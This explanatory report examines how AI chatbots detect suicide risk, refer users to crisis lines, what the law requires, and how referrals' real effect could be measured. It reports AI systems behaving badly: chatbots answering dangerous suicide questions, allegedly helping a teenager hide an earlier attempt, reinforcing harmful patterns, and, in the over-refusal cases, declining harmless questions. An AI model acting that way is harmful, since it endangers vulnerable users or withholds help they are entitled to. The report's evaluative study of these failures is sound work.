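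The classifier also flags fiction about suicide and, according to Anthropic's published crisis protocol, people asking how to help someone else. Many people who see the banner are therefore not suicidal. Anthropic says in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a page for users, that it would rather offer support when nobody needs it than miss someone who could use it.

False alarms are unavoidable because so few users are at risk. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of planning suicide in a given week. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag 135 people correctly and about 500 incorrectly, so almost four in five flags will be wrong. A wrong flag hardly matters if it only shows the user a banner they can dismiss, but it matters much more if it sends a message to their parents.

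Risk can also build up over several conversations, none of which looks alarming by itself. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In the company's tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes about what the user said.

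Even perfect detection of suicidal thoughts wouldn't show who will die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Clinicians weigh past attempts heavily, but a chatbot usually has no record of them. Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that ran the workshop, likewise describes the predictive power of any risk assessment as low in its summary, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*.

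### Banners, alerts and handoffs

The most common response is still a referral. Claude's banner lets users in the United States call or text 988 or text Crisis Text Line, and it directs users elsewhere to services in their region. Anthropic gets these listings from ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of crisis lines. Once shown, the banner does not appear again for about two hours. If a user said something more alarming half an hour later, only Claude's reply could repeat the referral.

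ChatGPT also uses ThroughLine's listings. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, users can contact a local line with one click, and the helpline prompt can appear in response to what they type or to web pages they view in OpenAI's browser. In April 2026 Google announced a "one-touch" interface for Gemini that connects people to a crisis line when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm (Google's *An update on our mental health work*).

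These buttons come close to a handoff, but the person still has to press one and then explain everything again, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passes the conversation on to the crisis line. This protects users' privacy, and some users would tell a chatbot much less if they thought a counsellor might read what they wrote.

In health care, a "warm handoff" means that a provider personally introduces a patient to the next provider. Saltz and Leibowicz write that research has found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The study they cite reports a correlation at a children's clinic with mental health staff on site, so it is weak evidence about connecting a stranger to a phone line. They also report that the workshop's participants considered warm handoffs from chatbots "largely unsolved".

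Some companies now alert someone the user knows. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI describes a feature that lets an adult nominate one other adult, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case and aim to finish within an hour. If they judge that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up in a worrying way but includes none of the chat.

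Unlike a phone number, this can bring help even if the person does nothing. But it works only for people who have someone they trust and have set it up beforehand, and an hour is a long time in an acute crisis. The warning could also make some people stop talking, much as fear of the police keeps some people from calling 988.

Companies leave less of the decision to the user when the user is a teenager. OpenAI already alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. In July 2026 Meta began doing the same for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, starting in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, according to The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with its AI* (2026). When a teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta will alert the parent anyway (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, 2026). That makes a missed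 case less likely, but some teenagers talk to a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know. In late 2025 Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats.

As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported users at risk of suicide to the police. OpenAI had said it didn't do so in order to respect users' privacy.

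OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI have not published how many of the users they refer go on to contact a crisis line. OpenAI says it does not monitor what happens after someone contacts one. Its page for users says research shows that talking to a counsellor significantly reduces distress and can stop people from acting on suicidal thoughts. Studies of calls are consistent with the claim about distress, though most had no comparison group. The claim that calls can stop people from acting on suicidal thoughts rests largely on what callers believed.

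### What the companies' figures count

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The first figure leaves out people who only hinted at their plans or never mentioned them. OpenAI warns that both estimates could change considerably as its methods improve.

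*An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 0.15% of them still show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is about 1.35 million people a week. The 988 line receives roughly 160,000 contacts a week. It serves only the United States, while ChatGPT's users are spread around the world, but the comparison suggests that even a small change in how chatbots respond could noticeably affect crisis lines.

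Both companies have also published scores for how well their models respond. The table compares models from late 2025 with earlier ones.

| Test | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, single messages with clear risk | 98.6% (Opus 4.5) | 97.2% (Opus 4.1) |
| Claude, conversations with several exchanges | 86% (Opus 4.5) | 56% (Opus 4.1) |
| Claude, real conversations resumed partway through | 91% (Opus 4.5) | 36% (Opus 4.1) |
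| ChatGPT, more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 91% (GPT-5, October 2025) | 77% (GPT-5, August 2025) |

Anthropic's scores measure how often a reply was "appropriate", and OpenAI's measure how often it complied with the company's own guidelines. In the third test, Anthropic had the new model continue conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which an older model had handled badly. Changing course is difficult because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Sonnet 4.5, another model of the same generation, responded appropriately only 73% of the time.

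Claude Opus 4.5 failed about ten times as often in longer conversations as on single messages. Length may not be the only reason, because the longer test is also stricter. For example, it checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. The score on longer conversations is still probably the more relevant one, because people in distress rarely send one clear message and stop.

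False refusals seem to be much rarer. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on these topics, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. That figure covers only the model's replies, not how often the banner appears needlessly.

Clinicians who compared replies for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesirable answers about self-harm and suicide from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an earlier model. But across all the mental health topics they rated, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore means that replies usually met OpenAI's standard, but most clinicians might not approve of 91% of them.

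More recent figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. It says its May 2026 update improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%.

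OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further gains in conversations where risk becomes clear only from context. Its tests on difficult prompts mainly measure whether the model's responses break OpenAI's safety policies, so a response can pass without persuading anyone to seek help.

The chatbots probably respond better in typical use than in the companies' tests. OpenAI tests its models on conversations they are likely to handle badly, and both companies run some tests without the extra safeguards in their products. OpenAI also estimates that the October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual use, but again it doesn't say how common such replies were before. The companies design and grade these tests themselves, which is a good reason to want outside tests.

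### What outside tests found

In a 2025 study that Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, RAND researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions about suicide. The chatbots were largely consistent when the risk was very high or very low, but their answers to intermediate-risk questions varied. ChatGPT and Claude sometimes answered dangerous questions directly, while Gemini refused some harmless ones, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. ChatGPT also declined to recommend online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, which is a serious failure because the person is asking for a referral.

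Chatbots intended for mental health support don't necessarily do better. Researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them for mental health care, and rated each as adequate, marginal or inadequate depending on whether and how it intervened. Scienceline reported that the mental health chatbots fell short.

Chatbots have the most trouble with subtle or gradual signs of risk. In November 2025 Common Sense Media, a child safety nonprofit, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as mental health support for teenagers. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the chatbots usually gave the 988 number when a message was explicit but missed warning signs that emerged over a long conversation. The nonprofit rated the risk to teenagers "unacceptable". Tests reported in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) suggest that the problem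 persisted in May.

A few weeks before the Common Sense test, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. The two findings seem to conflict but could both be correct. OpenAI's published example of its own test used conversations in which people asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, and refusing an explicit request late in a conversation is easier than noticing that someone has slowly become suicidal.

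Common Sense Media (2026) was more positive about Claude when it tested the chatbot again. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude showed crisis resources, including a way to call or text 988 directly, and it maintained its response when they pushed back or changed the subject. The testers still advised teenagers against using Claude for emotional support, because it often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer.

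A correct referral also has to work in the user's country. When a reporter in London told several chatbots about being in distress and asked for a crisis line, only ChatGPT and Gemini gave accurate local numbers at the first request. When the reporter used a VPN to appear to be in another country, the numbers changed to match that country, so people who use a VPN for privacy may get a line they can't reach. One person's test can't show how often chatbots make these mistakes, but they matter because someone who has decided to call may not try a second time.

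Model capability does not seem to fully explain the differences between companies. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to mental health crises and concluded that safety engineering matters for reliability beyond a model's size or whether its weights are public. Some safeguards are features of a particular app. Anthropic's published protocol describes the banner as part of its consumer product, and Meta lets developers who build on its Llama models decide whether to turn on crisis features. Two apps using the same model could therefore handle the same message very differently.

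### Referrals that end the conversation

A chatbot can also use a referral to end the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce several chatbots' replies to similar dangerous requests. Two of these replies would count as providing crisis resources, but one acknowledges the person's pain, lists several crisis lines and suggests talking to a friend or relative, while the other only refuses the request and links to an international directory.

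In a 2025 study, Santos and colleagues had four mental health professionals define five things a good reply should do: acknowledge the risk, express concern, encourage the person to seek help, name a specific resource and invite them to keep talking. Few of the six models they tested consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues, also in 2025, found that the open model OLMo became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of suicide risk, whereas a crisis counsellor would normally become more likely to do so.

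Companies have reasons to make a chatbot stop the conversation when it detects suicide risk. Safeguards fail most often in long conversations, and a model that tends to agree with its user could reinforce hopeless thoughts. Common Sense Media adds that an empathetic chatbot can feel helpful while delaying contact with a human. Stopping at least gives the person a reason to look for help elsewhere.

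The opposing argument is that many people won't look for help elsewhere. If someone just wants to chat, as many of the Koko users did, refusing and giving them a phone number may end the only conversation they were willing to have. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting a person off in a crisis may itself be harmful, and the RAND researchers call these hard stops a possible missed opportunity.

These tests can't show which response works best, because the users were invented and there was no later behaviour to observe. The best response may be to keep talking while repeatedly offering an easy way to reach a counsellor, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they try to do. No published trial has shown that this leads more people to get help than a short refusal does.

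### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which passed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026, was the first US law to set safeguards for companion chatbots. Companies may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless they have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm (California Legislature, *CA SB243*). The protocol must also refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and companies must publish its details (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). When a company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break.

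From 1 July 2027, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* also requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. They must also describe their protocols, but may not include personal information about users. The office will post the data online, and the California Department of Public Health plans to use them to recommend further policies.

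The law doesn't require companies to report how many people saw a referral or how many contacted a crisis line. One person who sees ten banners is counted as ten referrals, and a company that hides its banner for two hours after each appearance will report fewer referrals than one that doesn't.

A second California bill, proposed in 2026, would go much further. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a chatbot would have to refer a user to 988 after a "credible crisis expression". If the user made another within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the case. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, which runs a crisis line, sponsored the bill.

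Requiring a human to review serious cases is a safeguard, but the pause would cut people off just when they had said twice that they were in danger, and the wait could be long. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users in California and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of planning suicide. If a tenth of those people did so twice within 72 hours, moderators would have about 1,500 cases a week, in a queue that also included false alarms. Each person would get no reply until a moderator reached their case.

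New York also requires chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users, according to the *Parent's Guide* from AWKO Law, a firm that represents families suing chatbot companies. The firm reports that the US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April 2026. The bill would ban chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm, require companion platforms to check users' ages, and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. The full Senate had not yet voted on it when the firm published its guide.

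Courts may set some of the rules. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that some of its bots falsely presented themselves as licensed medical professionals, according to Axios. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* describes other lawsuits alleging that companies including Google and OpenAI design chatbots that lead users to self-harm. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would handle the mental health cases against it with care and respect for the people involved, and urged people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court.

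### Using AI instead of a crisis line

Chatbots might also replace crisis lines for some people in distress. This is a reasonable worry because far more adults under 50 in Ueda-Ballmer's survey named generative AI than 988 as a source of support. Ueda-Ballmer, writing for Syracuse University's Maxwell School, takes the result as a sign of how many people still hesitate to seek formal help.

People who use AI for mental health support are more distressed than average. Ueda and colleagues (2026) found that respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI this way (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.15). Those with suicidal thoughts had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users (1.49 to 3.95). People in distress have more reason to look for support, so these findings don't show that AI made their distress worse.

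Of the 511 respondents who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28.4% said they had gone less often since they began using AI for the same purpose. This is the most direct evidence that AI is replacing professional care, but some of them may have gone less often because they had recovered, lost their insurance or finished treatment. The figure also covers only appointments with professionals, and someone who replaces therapy sessions with a chatbot could still call 988 in a crisis.

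Contacts with 988 have kept growing as chatbots have spread, so if some people are using chatbots instead of 988, there are too few of them to reverse the trend. In the June Ipsos poll, adults under 50 were nine times as likely as older adults to have contacted 988 (NAMI, 2026). This age group also often names AI as a source of support. Chatbots may be referring many of these people to 988, or contacts might have grown even faster without chatbots.

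Outages could help show whether a chatbot increases or reduces contacts with 988. If a popular chatbot stopped working for three hours, researchers could compare contacts during the outage with contacts at the same time on similar days. The line would normally receive about 2,900 contacts in three hours, enough to detect a change of about 5% if the count varied only by chance. A rise during the outage would suggest that the chatbot usually reduces contacts, and a fall would suggest the opposite. Real counts vary more than that, and many users would switch to another chatbot, so researchers would need to combine several outages.

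## How to measure the safety value of a chatbot's referrals

From 2027, California will publish how many referrals each companion chatbot issued in the previous year. A high count could mean that a chatbot is reaching many people in danger, or that it often refers people who aren't, such as users writing sad fiction. To estimate how many deaths the referrals prevented, we would also need to know how much danger the users were in, how many contacted a crisis line because of the referral, how many of those got through, and how much the conversation lowered their risk.

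### From referrals to deaths prevented

Multiplying these quantities gives an estimate of the deaths prevented in a year:

$$D = N \times r \times s \times u \times a \times e$$

$N$ is the number of people at risk who use the chatbot, and $r$ is their average risk of dying by suicide within the year without a referral. The chatbot detects a share $s$ of these people and shows them a referral. The referral leads a share $u$ of those who see it to contact a crisis line when they otherwise would not have. The line answers a share $a$ of those contacts, and each answered contact cuts the person's risk by a proportion $e$.

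Suppose, purely for illustration, that a million users have a yearly suicide risk of 0.001, so 1,000 of them would die. The chatbot refers 80% of the users (800,000) to a crisis line. Because of the referral, an extra 2% of those people (16,000) contact a line, and 90% of them (14,400) get an answer. At the same risk, about 14 of those who got an answer would have died. If the contact cuts their risk by 10%, it prevents about 1.4 deaths, or one for every 556,000 referrals.

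| Change to the example | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| The chatbot refers everyone at risk | 1.8 |
| The referral adds contacts from 0.2% of people | 0.14 |
| The referral adds contacts from 10% of people | 7.2 |
| Contact cuts risk by 1% | 0.14 |
| Contact cuts risk by 30% | 4.3 |
| 0.2% added contacts and a 1% cut in risk | 0.014 |
| 10% added contacts and a 30% cut in risk | 21.6 |

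The last two results differ by a factor of 1,500, yet both come from 800,000 referrals.

Some of the inputs are reasonably well known. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial of outreach to American outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts, in which 45 of 18,644 patients died from self-harm within 18 months. That is about 0.16% a year, so a baseline risk of 0.1% is plausible for a broader group of chatbot users. The 988 line answers about 90% of its calls.

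The added share of contacts is much less certain. In the American search campaign described earlier, only 0.6% of ad displays led to a call, and some of those calls would have happened anyway. A chatbot may be more persuasive than an ad, but nobody has published a comparable figure for one. The effect of a contact on long-term risk is the least certain input. Hoffberg and colleagues found only one randomised trial of crisis lines that measured outcomes after the call, and every group in it received a programme.

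The formula also assumes that the people who make contact have the same risk as everyone else. To correct this, $r$ should be the risk among people who make contact because of the referral. If their yearly risk is 0.3%, like that of callers to the Veterans Crisis Line, the example gives 4.3 deaths prevented instead of 1.4. If their risk is only 0.05%, it gives 0.7.

There is some reason to expect the lower figure. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey on chatbots and emotional support, asked people to rank six replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three replies continued the conversation, and three offered crisis resources or a human. Preferences were scored from −3 to 3, with positive scores favouring resources or a human. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged 1.30, those with such thoughts averaged 0.54, and those with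 two or more markers of risk averaged 0.07. Survey preferences may not match behaviour in a crisis, but referrals may appeal less to the users who most need them than to the average user.

The estimate also depends on how long the benefit lasts. Among veterans who called their crisis line, about 22% of the suicides within a year occurred in the first month. If a call cut the risk by 10% for that month and had no effect afterward, the risk over the whole year would fall by only about 2%, and the estimate in the example would be 0.3 deaths prevented.

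Finally, the formula covers only the referral, which changes what 2% of users do, while the rest of the conversation affects all of them. If the chatbot's other replies raised the average risk among the million users by 0.15%, they would cause 1.5 deaths and cancel the benefit of the referrals. If those replies lowered the risk by 1%, they would prevent ten deaths, about seven times as many as the referrals.

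### What a company can take credit for

One view is that a company deserves credit for following accepted practice. A doctor who refers a patient to a specialist has done the right thing even if the patient never goes. Likewise, a company controls what its chatbot writes but not whether the user calls or anyone answers. The law mostly reflects this view. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that nearly a dozen US states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and connect users to crisis resources.

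But almost every chatbot would earn this credit. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply.

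Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. A simple count of referrals would be about eleven per conversation for Gemini and about one for Claude. But Gemini asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, though they rarely suggested help again.

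Nobody knows which approach is better for the user. Nepal and colleagues note that neither resembles the training ordinary people get in helping someone who is suicidal, which teaches them to find out what stops the person from accepting help. The chatbots asked about this in only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help after a refusal. The chatbots that gave up sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. These figures may not match what users see, because the models were tested without the extra safeguards in consumer apps and real people's refusals vary more than scripted ones.

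Repeating a referral can also backfire. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI in a mental health crisis, one respondent complained that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". Counting referrals would treat each of those messages as a success, even though the respondent never called and went to sleep instead.

The number of times a chatbot refers a user to help can't settle whether its conversations were safe, as a lawsuit against OpenAI shows. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had shown serious risk factors for years before using ChatGPT.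 In the plaintiffs' account, reported by Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. The chatbot allegedly gave him harmful information, helped him hide the signs of an earlier attempt, and often offered no crisis resources. It could have done all of this and still referred him to help more than 100 times.

A stricter measure counts only contacts that would not have happened without the referral. Companies can measure this, and it rewards them for making referrals persuasive. It could also tempt them to urge everyone to call, including people who are merely sad, which would raise the number of contacts and lengthen the wait for people in danger. It would also miss some good results, such as a user phoning a friend.

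Under the strictest standard, a referral has safety value only if fewer people attempt suicide or die because of it. That is the right goal, but a single company can't test for it using deaths alone. In the example, the referral lowers the risk among the people who see it by 0.18%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 4.8 billion people in each of two groups, which together exceed the world's population.

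These views conflict less if the credit a company gets depends on what it claims. Giving users referrals supports a claim that the company follows accepted practice. If it claims that its referrals bring people to crisis lines, it should be able to show that they lead to additional contacts, and even that wouldn't justify saying that it saves lives.

### The case for cheap referrals

Weak evidence is not a good reason to stop referring people. If reading the referral takes five seconds, 800,000 people spend about 1,100 hours on it in total. At half an hour each, the 14,400 answered contacts would take 7,200 hours of crisis counsellors' time. That is 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, for each death prevented, which would be well worth it. Even if contact cut risk by only 1%, preventing one death would take 25 years of one counsellor's work, and the conversations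 would also comfort many people who would not have died by suicide.

This argument assumes that the referral does no harm, but the outreach trial shows why that assumption needs testing. In addition to usual care, staff offered some patients a short, inexpensive online course in skills for managing distress, based on a respected therapy. Over 18 months, 206 of these patients harmed themselves or died from self-harm, compared with 162 in a similarly sized group that received only usual care (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). A crisis line number is a different kind of offer, and chance may have exaggerated the result. But the trial shows that good intentions and low cost don't make an offer safe, and that a large trial can detect unexpected harm.

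Chatbots have good reason to show referrals because they are easy to provide, but that doesn't justify counting each one as a benefit. The number of referrals shown is a surrogate outcome, which is useful only if improving it reliably improves the outcome that matters. Repeating a banner raises this number but might make users less likely to call. Even measures closer to the real outcome can disagree, as stated intentions and clicks did in the Dutch helpline trial.

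Smith and colleagues separate these levels in their plan to study the fees that fund 988. They treat the number of calls and the answer rate as measures of how well states carry out the policy. Timely care is a separate outcome, and so are suicide attempts and deaths. Companies could report their results in the same way.

### Comparing two kinds of referral

A company can measure added contacts without denying anyone help if it randomly assigns users to one of two kinds of referral. One group would see the current banner. The other would see the same banner, and the chatbot would also ask what might stop them from calling, respond to the answer, and offer the number again. The Koko and Dutch trials did this on a small scale, and the Department of Veterans Affairs did something similar when it randomised who signed its follow-up letters.

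Large chatbots have more than enough users for such a trial. If 2.0% of people contact a crisis line after the ordinary banner and 2.5% after the more persuasive one, a trial would need about 13,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI could recruit both groups in a few hours, although it would want to run the trial longer to cover nights and weekends.

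The company should randomise people rather than conversations, so that nobody sees both versions, and compare everyone assigned to each version, whether or not they responded to it. Comparing only the people who responded would confuse the effect of the offer with differences between people who accept it and people who don't. In the outreach trial, for example, patients who started a programme and dropped out within three months had the highest risk of self-harm, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*.

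This design shows which referral works better, but not how much the ordinary one achieves, because everyone gets at least that. Staggered launches can help. A company could release a new feature, such as a button that connects the user directly to a crisis line, in randomly chosen regions first and elsewhere a few weeks later. Everyone would still get the ordinary referral in the meantime. Researchers would compare total contacts with crisis lines between the two sets of regions.

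The 988 line receives about 160,000 contacts a week. If half of these came from the early regions, the feature would have to add about 1,100 contacts in a week to stand out from chance. Real contact numbers vary by more than chance alone, so researchers would need several weeks of data and each region's earlier contact numbers. Location-based routing makes regional comparisons easier for calls than for texts.

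### Counting the people who arrive

Chatbot companies can record who taps a button to contact a crisis line, but the crisis line knows who reaches it. ThroughLine, which supplies crisis line listings to Anthropic and OpenAI, says on its *Privacy & Security* page that it anonymously tracks actions to contact a helpline and gives its partners anonymous reports. It can't see the conversation that follows, so a person who tapped may have hung up before anyone answered or never placed the call.

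Codes could link contacts with a crisis line to the chatbot referrals that led to them. A chatbot's button could open a text message that already contains a short code, open a web chat with the code in its address, or dial a number that serves as the code and forwards to the crisis line. Everyone shown the same version of the referral would get the same code, so it would identify the version and not the person. Each month, the line would tell the company how many contacts came in under each code and how many were answered.

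Codes miss anyone who remembers the number and dials it later or from another phone. This matters most when a trial compares a button with plain text. If a button makes people tap instead of dialling the number themselves, coded arrivals will rise even if no more people make contact. Staggered launches avoid this problem because they use total contacts. Counsellors could also ask a random sample of callers how they found the line, once the urgent part of the call is over.

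### The effect of contact itself

A trial of two referrals can also be used to estimate what contact with a crisis line does for the people who make it. This is the encouragement design described earlier, which divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in contacts:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0}{\bar{D}_1 - \bar{D}_0}$$

$\bar{Y}_1$ and $\bar{Y}_0$ are the shares of people who attempt suicide after the persuasive referral and after the ordinary one. $\bar{D}_1$ and $\bar{D}_0$ are the shares who contact a line. In the earlier practice-call example, the numerator was −1 percentage point and the denominator was 10 percentage points, so calling lowered the risk of an attempt by ten percentage points.

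Bansak (2016), in *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects*, sets out five assumptions behind this estimate. For a chatbot trial they mean the following:

- Chance decides who gets which referral.
- The persuasive referral changes how many people make contact.
- One person's referral doesn't affect anyone else. This fails if the extra callers make others wait longer.
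- The referral affects suicide attempts only through contact with the line. This fails if a kinder message is itself a comfort.
- The persuasive referral doesn't put off anyone who would have called after the ordinary one. This fails if being asked twice annoys some people.

A company can guarantee random assignment and check the number of contacts, but the other assumptions are partly a matter of judgement.

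A company choosing between two referrals needs only the numerator of the ratio, which is the effect on everyone assigned the persuasive version. That estimate remains valid even if the message helps in other ways. The ratio is more useful to a crisis line that wants to know whether its conversations work.

Low uptake makes both hard to measure. If $\pi$ is the added share of people who make contact, the number of people a trial needs is roughly

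$$n_{\pi} \approx \frac{n_{1}}{\pi^2}$$

where $n_1$ is the number it would need if everyone in one group made contact and nobody in the other did. The table assumes that 10% of people would attempt suicide without contact and that contact lowers this to 9%.

| Added share who make contact | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| 100% | 28,000 |
| 50% | 113,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million |
| 2% | 71 million |

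At 2% uptake, the trial needs 2,500 times as many people as it would with full uptake. Raising uptake to 10% would cut that number by a factor of 25, so a company should develop the most persuasive referral it can before running such a trial.

Bansak warns that this simple scaling can mislead. It is accurate only if people who would call anyway, and people who never would, resemble those whom the referral persuades. People who call without prompting are probably in more danger than those who call because of the referral. In one of Bansak's simulations, with 650 people and a 30% added share, a test of the difference between the groups detected the effect 77% of the time, while a test of the ratio detected it only 61% of the time.

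The ratio also becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, because a tiny change in the number of contacts can then change the result dramatically. *A Two-stage Inference Procedure for Sample Local Average Treatment Effects* (2024) describes a remedy in which researchers first test whether the prompt clearly changed uptake. If it did, they use the ordinary confidence interval. Otherwise, they use a method that stays valid when the prompt has little effect on uptake, although the resulting interval may be too wide to be very useful.

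### Following people up

Attempts and deaths are rare, so a trial of chatbot referrals could start by measuring suicidal thoughts. About 40% of the suicidal callers whom Gould and colleagues interviewed had such thoughts again within about two weeks. Suppose contact with a line reduces that share from 40% to 30%, and a good handoff leads an extra 10% of people to make contact. The trial would then need about 37,500 people in each group to answer a follow-up question, which is feasible for a large chatbot. If the handoff led only an extra 2% to make contact, the trial would need more than 900,000 in each group.

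It is best to ask people to join the study before they see either referral, preferably when they are not in crisis. If the company asks afterwards, the more persuasive referral could affect who agrees, and the groups would no longer be comparable. Many people will ignore follow-up messages, and those who died can't answer them, so some participants could give researchers permission to link their details to health and death records.

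The outreach trial shows that this can work at scale. Its protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, used a modified Zelen design, in which researchers randomise eligible patients first and then contact only those assigned to be offered a programme. Everyone kept their usual care, and researchers identified later suicide attempts and deaths from medical, insurance and state death records. Only 31% to 39% of the patients offered a programme took an active part, but the records also covered those who didn't. Reger and colleagues also linked calls to the Veterans Crisis Line with health records.

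Most crisis lines have no such records. *Outcomes Used for the Evaluation of Mental Health Helplines* (2024), a review of 18 studies, found that anonymity usually made long-term follow-up difficult. It also found no agreement on which outcomes show that a helpline works. Chatbot companies could help with follow-up because many of their users have accounts, so the company can contact them again without the crisis line having to learn who they are.

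### What companies should report

A short set of measures would say much more than the number of referrals.

| Measure | Where it would come from | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the chatbot missed, and false alarms | Clinicians reading a sample of conversations, flagged and unflagged | A company that misses more people reports fewer referrals and may seem to have fewer users in danger |
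| Replies after a user refuses help | Scripted tests and the same sample | Almost every chatbot passes a test of the first reply |
| Added contacts per 1,000 people referred | Randomised comparisons, with crisis lines counting arrivals | Some people would have called anyway |
| Contacts answered, and how much danger the callers were in | Crisis lines, as totals | Extra contacts may go unanswered or come from people at little risk |
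| Later suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths | Follow-up and linked records, with consent | Contact may not help |
| Harm from the conversation or the referral | The same sample, users' reports and follow-up | Referrals can appear in a conversation that makes someone worse |

The harms measured should include replies that encourage suicide, give dangerous information or discourage users from telling another person about their suicidal thoughts. They should also include cases where the referral itself leads users to stop talking about these thoughts or results in an emergency visit they didn't want.

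Missed cases are the hardest to count. Hanson notes that chatbots often overlook passive remarks about death, which makes state-required referral totals unreliable. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs in a week, a random sample of 10,000 users would include only about 15 of them. Clinicians would do better to read flagged conversations, others picked out by a more sensitive classifier, and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the results to represent all users.

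Researchers have already built tools for some of these measures. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, scores whole conversations on whether the chatbot recognises risk and guides the user towards human help. Bentley, who works at Spring Health, and other researchers have compared its scores with clinicians' judgements. SIM-VAIL tests for harm, and its developers found in 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots that the chatbots could reinforce harmful psychological patterns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The research organisation Transluce built a test that covers both helpful and harmful behaviour, and used data on how people talk to AI to make the simulated users more realistic (Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026)).

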